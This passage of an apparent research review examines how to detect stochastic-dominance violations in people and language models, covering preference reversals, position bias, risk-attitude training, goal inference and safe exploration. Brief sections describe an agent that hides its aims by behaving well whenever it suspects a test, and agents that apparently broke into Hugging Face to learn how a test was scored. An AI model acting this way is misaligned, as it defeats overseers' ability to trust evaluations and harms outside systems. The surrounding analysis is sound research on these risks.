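Suppose state 2 has a known probability of 1/3, while the probabilities of states 1 and 3 are unknown. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may buy more of the asset that pays in state 2 than of a cheaper asset that pays in state 1. Her portfolio is dominated if each state has a probability of 1/3, but it need not be if she thinks state 1 is less likely than that. Now suppose the prices of the two uncertain assets are swapped, and she buys more of the state 2 asset than of the state 3 asset, which is now the cheaper one. To justify both purchases, she would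 have to believe that states 1 and 3 each have a probability below 1/3. No single set of beliefs allows this, because the two probabilities must add up to 2/3.

The study therefore tests dominance in two ways. The first test uses only what participants knew and the symmetry between states 1 and 3, and 68.2% of participants had efficiency scores above 0.9. The second treats all three states as equally likely, and only 44.8% scored above 0.9. So some apparent violations of dominance come from the probabilities the observer assumes, and caution about unknown odds can explain them. Participants' choices were about as consistent with some utility function, and with expected utility, as those in the experiment with known odds.

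### Preferences that neither method detects

The two methods' rates measure different things. Birnbaum designed his pairs to produce a particular mistake, so a rate of 70% shows how strong that mistake is, not how often people choose dominated lotteries in general. Budget lines don't target any one mistake and show how much each violation costs, but they also pick up violations caused by imprecise clicks.

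Budget lines also fail to detect a taste for surprise, at least if surprise depends on the variance. The participant who bought (40, 20) could have bought about (26.7, 46.7) for the same 100 tokens. The prizes in both portfolios differ by $20, so the variance is the same, but the second portfolio's larger and smaller prizes are each about $6.70 higher. Every dominated portfolio on the line has a better counterpart with the same variance. A person who values a gamble at its average plus some multiple of its variance will therefore never choose a dominated portfolio, however much she enjoys surprise. She will put all her tokens into the cheaper asset, as a risk-neutral investor would.

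The branch-splitting pairs can reveal her violations of dominance, because the worsened lottery has a slightly higher variance as well as a lower average. With prizes of $6, $8 and $99, she would choose the worsened lottery if she added more than about 0.03 times the variance to the average. But she would also choose it in the split display, where most people choose the better lottery.

Someone with a fixed liking for gambling, who uses one utility function for sure outcomes and another for risky ones, passes both kinds of test. She compares gambles as any expected-utility agent would, and every pair in Birnbaum and Navarrete's booklet consisted of two gambles. On a budget line, the only sure outcome is an equal split, which is never dominated, and she can gamble by buying more of the cheaper asset. To detect her violation of dominance, an experimenter would have to offer her a choice between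 a sure dollar and an even chance of a dollar or nothing.

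## Detecting violations in language models

Experimenters can ask a language model which of two gambles it prefers, as they would ask a person. They can also repeat the question hundreds of times, because each new session starts with no memory of earlier answers. Most of these experiments measure risk aversion or consistency. Few direct tests of first-order dominance have turned up, and the two that come closest do not rule out violations.

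### Choices, prices and budgets

Before writing a token, the model gives every possible token a numerical score. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the answers A and B, the odds of A against B are

P(A)/P(B) = e^[(s(A) − s(B))/τ]

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists have long used the same formula for noisy human choices. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, an experimenter can read the scores directly. With other models, she usually has to estimate the odds from repeated answers.

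At any positive temperature τ, the model will sometimes choose a dominated option. If the better option scores 3 points higher, the model picks the worse one 4.7% of the time when τ is 1 and 18% of the time when τ is 2. A low violation rate may therefore be due only to the temperature. Temperature alone cannot explain a rate above one half, because raising the temperature moves the rate towards one half but never past it.

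Asking the same question twice reveals less about a model than about a group of people. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues could separate stable preferences from slips because some participants chose the dominated lottery both times. Separate calls to a model with the same prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. If the model picks the dominated lottery 30% of the time, it will pick it in both of two calls 9% of the time, whatever the cause, so the experimenter has to change the question to learn about the cause.

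A researcher can also ask the model for a price, such as the lowest sum for which it would sell a gamble. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the St. Petersburg game because it produces an explicit bid. Prices can reveal violations that choices between gambles miss. For example, an agent with a fixed liking for gambling may demand more for a gamble than the gamble could ever pay. Another test compares prices for shortened St. Petersburg games. If both games pay nothing when heads has not appeared, one that stops after 20 tosses dominates one that stops after 10, so the model should never give the longer game a lower price.

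Budget experiments need little adaptation for language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes giving a model a role, a set of prices and an income, asking it to divide the money, and checking whether its purchases are consistent. The role should stay the same within each batch, since a model playing a retired teacher may reasonably buy different things from one playing a student. Like a person, a model could pass this test and still buy dominated portfolios, so testing for dominance also requires telling the model the probabilities. Models have the advantage over human subjects of typing their amounts, so a purchase of 34 units of the more expensive asset and 32 of the cheaper one cannot be the result of an imprecise click.

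*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that the results depend on the prompt, the model and its version. It recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

### Order, wording and familiar questions

Many models favour an option because of where it appears in the list. Buchanan and Foster measured this by offering models pairs of identical portfolios. Their score is 1 if the model chooses each label equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 0.836, but GPT-4o scored 0.009, and Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both scored 0.000. All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 tended to choose the first option. Replacing the letters A and B with randomly chosen labels made no meaningful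 difference, which suggests that position mattered more than the letters. Researchers usually correct for this by showing each pair in both orders and combining the results.

Instructions can also create or conceal a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, a condition closely related to the sure-thing principle. For the last two, the experimenters tell the model to maximise money so that they know in advance how it should rank the lotteries. This is sensible for those tests, but the same instruction would hide a preference for risk or surprise.

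Published test questions cause a different problem, because a model may have been trained on both the question and a description of how most people answer it. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) can separate imitation from evaluation by telling models what most people supposedly chose before presenting them with lotteries on a fair coin. In one version, most people reject the lotteries with larger losses, as loss-averse people would. In another, most people accept nearly all of the lotteries. The supposed experiment has either 43 or 10,583 participants. A model that only evaluates the payoffs should change its answers little between versions.

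### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. For example, someone might prefer an 80% chance of $10 to a 25% chance of $32, but ask $7 for the first and $9 for the second. Both gambles pay $8 on average, and neither dominates the other.

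A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for such reversals. It used 28 pairs like the one above and eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. For each pair, the model was asked in separate calls to choose between the gambles, to price the first and to price the second. Each task was run in three prompt formats and at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, which affect how much work the model does before answering. Each combination was repeated ten times, for a total of 25,920 calls.

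Because the choices and prices came from separate sessions, the experimenter compared their frequencies. Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and let v be the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price, counting a tie as half. If we pair the answers at random, the rate of disagreement is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, the disagreement rate is 0.59. Some of this could be noise, since two sets of random answers drawn with the same probabilities would still sometimes disagree. But however the answers are paired, the rate can't fall below |c − v|, which is 0.45 here.

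The table gives the averages for the main format, which stated probabilities as decimals.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lowest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most reversals went in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. More reasoning reduced disagreement in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. But much of the reduction came from answers becoming less scattered. The part of the disagreement that a better pairing could have removed fell from 14.2 to 3.6 percentage points, while the unavoidable part fell only from 34.2 to 27.1.

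Presentation order, refusals and unreadable answers cannot explain the results, because each gamble appeared first equally often, no model refused outright, and only nine answers were unreadable. Longer answers may explain part of the improvement, since the highest settings produced about ten times as much visible text on average. They cannot explain all of it, because Gemini improved even though its answers became slightly shorter.

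A reversal does not violate dominance, but it makes a model's preferences circular if the model would trade at the prices it names. In the example, a trader could sell the riskier gamble to the model for $9, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for $7. The model may never have to make these trades, and its prices and choices may be answers to different questions. It may give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing and to the size of the prize when pricing. The models may also have learned the pattern from published accounts of the human experiments.

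### The eight dominance checks

The rate of disagreement was low on the eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. The models could evidently compare gambles consistently when one was better, so the reversals seem to arise when a model has to weigh a higher chance of winning against a larger prize.

The low rate is encouraging, but it measures only whether choices and prices agree. It would also be low if a model always chose the dominated gamble and always priced it higher. That would be strange with eight simple pairs, and it is much more likely that the models usually favoured the better gamble. Counting how often they chose the dominated gamble and how often they priced it higher would measure violations directly.

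A model that satisfies dominance on a few easy pairs may still violate it on harder ones. Birnbaum and Navarrete's students rarely violated dominance on easy pairs but usually did on pairs with split branches. An experimenter could test whether a model also errs when a prize appears in two branches by using both the ordinary and the fully split display. The test would need unfamiliar prizes, since the model's training data may include the original pairs.

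### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States, using three pairs of gambles. Seven of the models were commercial, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other 13 were open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, some at intermediate stages of training.

| First gamble | Second gamble | Higher average |
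|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | First |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | First |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | Second |

Each pair also had a version with losses. The experimenters varied the order and asked for either no explanation, one sentence of explanation, or a short mathematical argument. In some questions they stated the odds, and in others they showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

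The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like an agent who always picks the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Their answers barely changed with order or with whether the question concerned gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5 with that agent, and their answers changed much more with both factors. Neither group closely resembled people. The best match, Claude Haiku 4.5 from the second group, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human choices.

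Training for mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The ordinary version of a small Qwen 2.5 model behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not have the same effect as this training. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually brought the model's choices closer to maximising the average payoff, but asking for a mathematical one often undid some of that gain.

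None of the three pairs contains a dominated gamble, so the study tests risk neutrality, not dominance. A cautious agent could take the sure $3,500 and a bold one the 10% chance of $7 without being irrational. The results are still indirect evidence about dominance. An agent who always picks the higher average payoff never chooses a dominated lottery, so a reasoning model that follows this rule elsewhere will respect dominance too. Conversational models are a greater worry, because a strong enough preference for one position could lead them to choose a dominated gamble listed there.

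Three pairs are also too few to estimate a model's attitude to risk precisely. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which a gain of x has the value x^σ. A σ below 1 suggests caution, and a σ above 1 suggests a taste for risk. Their best estimate for GPT-5.1 with stated odds is 0.87, but the 95% interval they obtained by refitting simulated data runs from 1.28 to 1.35. Very different values of σ evidently fit the same choices almost equally well, and they warn against reading the parameters too precisely.

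### High returns with low risk

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. Seven were open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, and the other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model had to answer immediately with a single token. In one test, one portfolio had a higher expected return and a lower risk, and all twelve models always chose it.

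Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models respect stochastic dominance, but they tested a different relation. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 5% and 20%. If returns are normally distributed, the second is more likely to exceed any given return above 19%. Its chance of returning at least 40% is about 4%, compared with 0.3% for the first. Neither portfolio stochastically dominates the other, and a risk seeker could reasonably choose the second. The same is true of every pair in the test if returns are normal, because the better portfolio always has the lower standard deviation.

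A model can also get a perfect score while sometimes choosing the worse portfolio, because the test measures only whether the better portfolio has the higher score after a correction for position. Suppose being listed first adds 3 points to a portfolio's score and being better adds 1. If the better portfolio is first, the model nearly always picks it. If the worse one is first, it leads by 2 points and the model picks it 88% of the time. Averaged over both orders, the model would choose the worse portfolio about 45% of the time and still pass. The models in the experiment may have done much better than this, since Buchanan and Foster report that position decided the choice only when the portfolios were the same.

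They also estimated each model's aversion to risk, using the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is now the standard deviation, and both are in percent. A larger β means more caution. All twelve estimates were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). The difference is large enough to change some choices. Given a portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%, the formula predicts that Ministral will choose the first and Qwen the second.

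Like a fixed penalty on variance, this formula can violate dominance, so it cannot show whether a model does. It is the expected value of x − βx², an expression that falls once the return x exceeds 1/(2β). For Ministral, this happens at about 44%, so the formula ranks a sure return of 60% below a sure return of 44%. This doesn't show that Ministral would choose the lower return, because the formula fits the experiment's portfolios, whose expected returns were between 2% and 18%, and is not reliable for sure returns far above that range.

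### Classic biases and cycles

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models 16 questions from research on human psychology. The models, released between 2022 and 2024, came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Six questions concerned preferences and ten concerned beliefs, but none tested dominance. Each model answered every question 100 times.

Larger and newer models tended to answer preference questions more like people and belief questions more correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer to five of the six preference questions and the correct answer to all ten belief questions. In one preference question, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In a second version, she receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000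 or nothing. Each option leads to the same final winnings in both versions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did this every time, while Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions.

Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure option in both versions as rational. An expected-utility agent with a convex utility function would gamble in both, but they would classify its answers as "other". This category deserves a closer look in research on unusual risk preferences because it mixes a consistent taste for risk with answers that fit no utility function.

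Tests of transitivity must also separate error from preference. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, between 86% and 100% of each model's chains were consistent, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter condition. If a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. Any model with a single ranking and the same kind of random noise in every comparison would meet this condition.

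The open model gpt-oss-20b violated it on a set of moral dilemmas, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed. The dilemmas did not involve gambles, so the result is not direct evidence about dominance, but it is a reason not to treat every inconsistency in a model's answers as noise around one true ranking.

### Changing a model's attitude to risk

Developers can change how cautious a model is. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), adjusting the weights until the difference between the scores of A and B matched the one their formula required. One copy had a target β of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and the other 0.0045. On new portfolios, their estimated β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both copies still passed the test in which one portfolio had higher returns and lower risk. After training, position barely affected their choices when the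 portfolios were identical.

The same method could presumably produce a taste for surprise, since the trainer chooses the formula. Tests on stated gambles also need care, because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it, and the new portfolios in this experiment had the same format as those used in training.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) links a model's choices to its internal representations to steer its attitude to risk. It also maps the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct over gambles with three possible outcomes, and finds that neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory fits them. Both theories respect dominance, but the poor fit does not prove a violation, because other theories respect it too. The map would allow a direct check, because moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one should always make a gamble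 more attractive. Any region where this makes a gamble less attractive contains a violation.

Ordinary training may change risk attitudes as well. In a study of 50 models, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng linked training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour to greater risk aversion. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback partly explains why larger models answer questions about preferences more like humans do, though they did not test this. Instructions seem to have a weaker effect. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, human-like answers fell only modestly, and giving the models a detailed procedure did not help.

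### From stated gambles to tasks

A model working as an agent might choose a supplier or decide whether to run another test, usually without being told the exact odds. It has to estimate them from records, and Ge and colleagues found that this affects its choices. When they replaced stated odds with past payoffs, the leading reasoning models changed their choices only moderately, but conversational models moved much further from maximising the average payoff. Most of the open reasoning models also changed their choices a great deal, although they had done well with stated odds.

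Records can even make the worse option look better. The 10% chance of $7 has a lower true average than the 20% chance of $4. But if each gamble has its own independent history of 20 payoffs, the first will show at least as many wins as the second about a quarter of the time. Its record then dominates, because its wins are larger and at least as frequent. A model given only those records would be right to choose the first gamble, but an observer who knew the true odds might wrongly attribute that choice to the model's attitude to risk.

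The 25,920-call experiment suggests that the same model can choose different gambles depending on whether it picks an option directly or scores each option and takes the highest. Buchanan and Foster's results come from single-token answers, so it is unclear whether the same preferences would hold after longer deliberation.

Real tasks also include options that nobody should take. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others, and found that this often changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On their scale, where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 15. A model that is nearly indifferent between two options may therefore choose differently when an obviously bad third option is added.

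Risk attitudes may not carry over from one task to another. Both Claude models in the portfolio experiment were risk-averse. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a Claude model playing a gambling game with coloured boxes was strongly risk-seeking, as was a DeepSeek model. The two experiments used different Claude versions as well as different tasks, so either or both could explain the difference.

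An agent may also pick the worse of two suppliers to learn about it. An experimenter can remove this reason by making this the last choice in the task and telling the agent so. She can then give the suppliers records of equal length, with one dominating the other, and vary the suppliers' order and names. If the agent still picks the worse supplier most of the time, this is much stronger evidence about how it will act than its answer to a question about two lotteries.

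## What an observed violation can hide

Suppose a researcher offers a woman a choice between a certain $5 and a card from a face-down deck. The cards are all the same colour, and she thinks red and black are equally likely. A red card pays $5 and a black card pays $3. The certain $5 stochastically dominates the card, but she takes the card.

She may have misread the 3 as an 8 and thought the card could not pay less than $5. She may enjoy turning it over. She may want to learn the deck's colour because she will need it in the next round, where looking would cost her $2. Over both rounds, she then ends up with $5 or $3 if she draws the card, and $3 if she takes the sure payment and pays to look later, so the card is the better plan. Or she may draw a card because the researcher gives $2 to charity for each one drawn, which an observer who counts only her own winnings would miss.

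Of these four explanations, the wish to learn is the most convenient excuse, because it makes a bad result look like a deliberate effort to gather information. If an automated purchasing agent keeps buying from the worse of two suppliers, its developer can say that it was exploring, when it may have misread the records or may favour that supplier for a reason nobody intended. Behaviour that looks like exploration may not even produce much knowledge, since Viteri and colleagues showed that common curiosity bonuses can favour random displays over evidence.

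Anyone who explains a violation as exploration should say what the agent could learn, which later choice would change, and how much the agent would gain. These answers limit how much exploration can explain. In the ten-round game with two slot machine arms, trying the untested arm first raises average winnings by $1.70. If an agent judges the odds correctly and cares only about average winnings, but pays $3 to try that arm, the wish to learn cannot fully explain the choice.

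### Why behaviour does not identify the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent using a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants. The planner includes all the agent's skills and errors, and it turns any reward function into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

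For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the agent wants. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. The woman might want the card and be good at getting what she wants, want to avoid it and be perfectly bad at doing so, or want nothing at all and take cards automatically.

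Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific approach to such problems, does not work here, because absurd explanations like these are among the simplest. They also show how to reverse any sensible explanation with little added complexity. If we replace the reward function with its negative, and the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same. A man who always takes the $5 may like money and choose well, or hate money and choose as badly as possible. Watching him for longer would not help, since the result holds even for an observer who knows what he would do in every situation.

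Yet people judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they could not have deduced from observation alone. Such assumptions make inference possible. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), an observer who knows how a person departs from rationality can deduce her preferences from her behaviour. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) assumes that people plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. An observer with this model can infer people's goals even when they make mistakes.

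An experimenter who wants to explain a dominated choice also needs such assumptions. She might assume, for example, that lining up two lists of prizes helps people understand them but does not change what people want.

### Changing the choice

Three changes to the offer distinguish the four explanations. The table shows the choice each explanation would predict if it alone applied.

| Change to the offer | She misread a prize | She enjoys the surprise | She needs the colour later | She wants to help the charity |
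|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the dominance obvious | $5 | Card | Card | Card |
| Never reveal the card or its payoff | Card | $5 | $5 | Card |
| Make this the last round | Card | Card | $5 | Card |

The researcher can make the dominance obvious by writing out what each option pays for each colour and having the woman read the amounts back. If she had misread the 3, she will now take the $5. Hiding the result removes both the surprise and anything she could learn, so this test cannot show which of the two she wanted. Testing her in the last round can, because the card is still exciting but knowing its colour can no longer improve a later choice. Only the wish to help the charity would still lead her to turn down the $5 after all three changes.

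Charging for the card measures how strong the remaining reasons are. Suppose the woman understands the prizes, values money at its average, and gets $1.50 worth of pleasure from turning over a card. The card pays $4 on average, and learning the colour saves her $2. The most she would pay to have the card instead of the $5 is therefore

4 + 1.50 + 2 − 5 = $2.50

In the last round, the saving disappears and she would pay at most 50 cents. If the researcher also hides the result, she would take the card only if she were paid a dollar. If she still pays 25 cents for it, the card must give her something else worth $1.25, and the researcher should look for the payoff missing from the list.

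The break-even salary in Piray's model is a similar measure, but the price someone will pay for a single card can also reflect enjoyment of suspense, a wish to give to charity, or a mistake. Birnbaum and Navarrete's students offered money for dominated lotteries that they had probably misjudged, so a high price alone does not show that someone wants what she is buying.

### When the tests give the wrong answer

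Making the dominance obvious may change the rule the woman follows as well as her understanding. Diecidue and colleagues expect people who follow a crude rule about gambling to abandon it when one option is clearly better. An experimenter would then mistake a real, if shallow, taste for a misreading. The experimenter could also mistake a misreading for a taste, because some misunderstandings persist after explanation, as they did after the training by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues.

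Changing the stakes gives another way to tell inattention from a taste for surprise. Corrao and colleagues add a cost of information to their example of a bettor who wins b if she backs the right contestant. Her chance r of being right then satisfies

b + gb²(1 − 2r) = κ ln[r/(1 − r)]

where g is her taste for surprise and κ is the cost of a unit of information. The left side is what she gains from backing the right contestant instead of the wrong one, allowing for lost suspense. The right side is the cost of becoming slightly more accurate. The table uses κ = $2 and compares a bettor who has no taste for surprise with one for whom g is 0.1 per dollar.

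| Prize | Accuracy with no taste for surprise | Accuracy with a taste for surprise |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 62% | 62% |
| $10 | 99% | 84% |
| $50 | Almost 100% | 60% |

At $1 the two bettors look alike, because neither finds it worthwhile to acquire much information. At $50 the first is almost always right, while the second backs the wrong contestant 40% of the time. An observer who saw only the small bets would attribute both bettors' mistakes to carelessness. However, the comparison depends on measuring surprise by squared error.

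The best evidence for the test that hides the result comes from people earning rewards repeatedly. In *The Fun and Function of Uncertainty*, Shen, Hsee and Talloen (2018) ran a field experiment with 82 new members of a running club in Hong Kong. Half of them received five points for every lap. The others drew a card after each lap and received either three or five. A point was worth one Hong Kong dollar at a café. Over 15 days, the members with the worse, uncertain reward ran 13.9 laps on average, compared with 7.5 for the others. Lap counts varied widely, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Laboratory experiments found the same effect, but only when people learned the result immediately after each repetition.

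This fits the idea that people enjoy finding out. But no runner chose between the two rewards, so none directly violated dominance. The advantage also appeared only after people had begun repeating the task, not when they were deciding whether to start. A single question about two lotteries could therefore miss a taste that develops with experience.

It is also hard to hide a payoff from the person who receives it, because she can count the money. The researcher could add the payoff to several other random payments and pay her only the total. But someone who likes the act of taking a risk, whether or not she learns the result, would still take the card and look as if she had some unlisted goal.

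The last round works as a test only if the agent believes that no rounds follow and that the knowledge has no use elsewhere. A person may expect to meet the same deck next week. Someone who is curious will also keep drawing cards, as an active inference agent with an information bonus does in a one-round game. The researcher can solve both problems by revealing the deck's colour afterwards, whichever option the woman chooses. She then doesn't need to draw a card to learn the colour, but she still has to draw to get the suspense.

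Adding noise to the payoffs can also separate the explanations, because noise never raises the value of information but can raise suspense. Piray warns that this test can mislead when an agent mistakes noise in its results for a sign that the world is changing. Such an agent explores most where its observations are least informative, so it looks as if it enjoys surprise when it is trying to learn. A habit of repeating the last choice, or of trying whatever is unfamiliar, can also look like exploration.

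People and language models sometimes choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. So it is safer to offer the card at several fees and see when the agent stops taking it than to ask the agent to name a price.

All these tests can fail if the agent knows it is being tested. A person may take the $5 to avoid looking foolish, or take the card because she thinks the researcher hopes she will. An agent that wants to conceal its aim can choose the $5 whenever it suspects a test. So if the agent stops making the dominated choice after the changes, that is weaker evidence of an innocent explanation than continuing to make it would be of an unlisted goal.

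Some of the explanations are implausible for a language model that answers a single question about two stated lotteries. The session usually ends without either lottery being played, so the model has no result to enjoy or learn from. If it picks the dominated lottery, it more likely made a mistake, favored one position in the list or imitated human answers. Explanations that involve enjoying results or learning from them become plausible when the model works on a long task and sees what its choices lead to.

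### Harmful goals and perfect dominance

An agent can satisfy stochastic dominance in every choice and still have terrible goals, because the principle does not restrict how the agent ranks outcomes.

Suppose a poisoner ranks outcomes by how many people fall ill, preferring more to fewer. If the first of two poisons dominates the second by his ranking, the principle requires him to use the first. To respect the same principle, a doctor with the opposite ranking who had to choose between the two would have to choose the second, because reversing a ranking also reverses which option dominates.

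The woman's choice can be read in the same way. If she works for a firm that keeps her winnings and she wants the firm to lose money, the card dominates the $5 by her ranking. The observer sees a violation only because he assumes she wants the winnings to be high. An honest employee would take the $5, but so would an embezzler who planned to steal the winnings later.

Passing a test with money prizes shows that the agent chose as if it ranked larger prizes above smaller ones and understood the lotteries well enough to act on that ranking. It doesn't show what the agent would do with the money or how it values anything that was not part of the lotteries. An agent with harmful goals has a good reason to pass, since money and accurate choices are useful for almost any purpose. Passing is therefore some evidence of competence, which makes a harmful agent more dangerous.

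Some people also rank health outcomes differently when risk is involved, as Diecidue and colleagues noted. Such people could pass or fail a test of stochastic dominance depending on which ranking the experimenter used.

### When a rational explorer does harm

Exploration can be rational for the agent and still be unsafe. In the ten-round game, arm A pays a dollar half the time, while arm B has a 0.4 probability of being an arm that pays a dollar every time and otherwise never pays. In a riskier version of the game, if B is the kind that never pays, pulling it also has a 50% chance of permanently breaking the machine and ending the game.

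Always playing A still wins $5 on average. If the agent tries B first, it wins $10 with probability 0.4. With probability 0.3, B is a dud but the machine survives, and the agent wins $4.50 on average from the other nine rounds. With probability 0.3 the machine breaks and the agent wins nothing. The average is

0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 4.50 = $5.35

So an agent that maximises its average winnings should try B, even though A dominates B in the first round and trying B has a 30% chance of destroying the machine. If somebody else owns the machine and would lose $20 if it were destroyed, the owner loses $6 on average, while the agent gains 35 cents. The agent's calculation is correct for its own payoffs, which do not include the owner's loss.

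The four explanations can therefore be a poor guide to safety. Establishing that the agent was exploring rules out a misreading, but it leaves the owner no better off. The agent would stop trying B if it had to pay for the damage.

Information about a test can also be valuable to agents, and they may harm outsiders to get it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to understand how a test was scored. The investigation did not test whether the agents respected dominance.

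### Asking for help

Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees rely on trying everything. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain that this makes sense only if the agent can recover from every error. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent has no information about which is which, so no learning algorithm can do better than guess. An agent that avoids an unfamiliar action may miss Heaven, but one that tries it may end up in Hell.

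Regret is how much less an agent earns than some standard of comparison, and some researchers avoid the problem through their choice of standard. If the standard is the best anyone could do from the agent's present position, an agent in Hell incurs no further regret, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues reject this definition for dangerous tasks. They instead start the agent and a mentor from the same position and compare what the two earn.

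Their agent can ask the mentor to show it an action at any step. It asks when its situation is unlike those it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. They prove that both the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the proportion of steps on which it asks approach zero as the task gets longer. The agent can therefore become nearly self-sufficient without trying dangerous actions to find out what they do.

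The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and that similar situations call for similar actions. Learning can also be slow. If a situation has n dimensions and the task has T steps, the limit on total regret grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the limit on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. The agent may also learn to do no better than its mentor, who need not be very good.

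### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. Declining always earns 0 and reveals nothing, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent already has a way of acting that works in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations.

They first show why caution is necessary. Suppose that acting earns 1 minus L times the distance from the familiar situation, and that very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. An algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret, however well it behaves afterwards. Many standard methods have this fault because they begin by trying every action once.

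Caution also has a limit. Suppose the agent faces 100 rounds, every situation is 100 units from the familiar one, and L is 1. Acting either earns 1 point every time or loses 99 every time, and the agent begins with no evidence about which. Acting even once loses at least 99 points in the bad case, while never acting gives up 100 in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent's expected regret is at least 49.5 points whatever it does, or about half a point per round. The corresponding minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent cannot learn to avoid this regret even over a longer run.

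Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. The region is wider for longer tasks. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, average regret approaches zero, though again slowly when there are many dimensions.

The algorithm depends on a safe way to do nothing. A program that recommends investments can decline to recommend one, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may not be able to stop safely. Both methods also assume a definition of loss. In the slot machine example, the cautious agent would protect the owner's machine only if damage to it reduced the agent's reward, and the agent with a mentor would protect it only if the mentor did.
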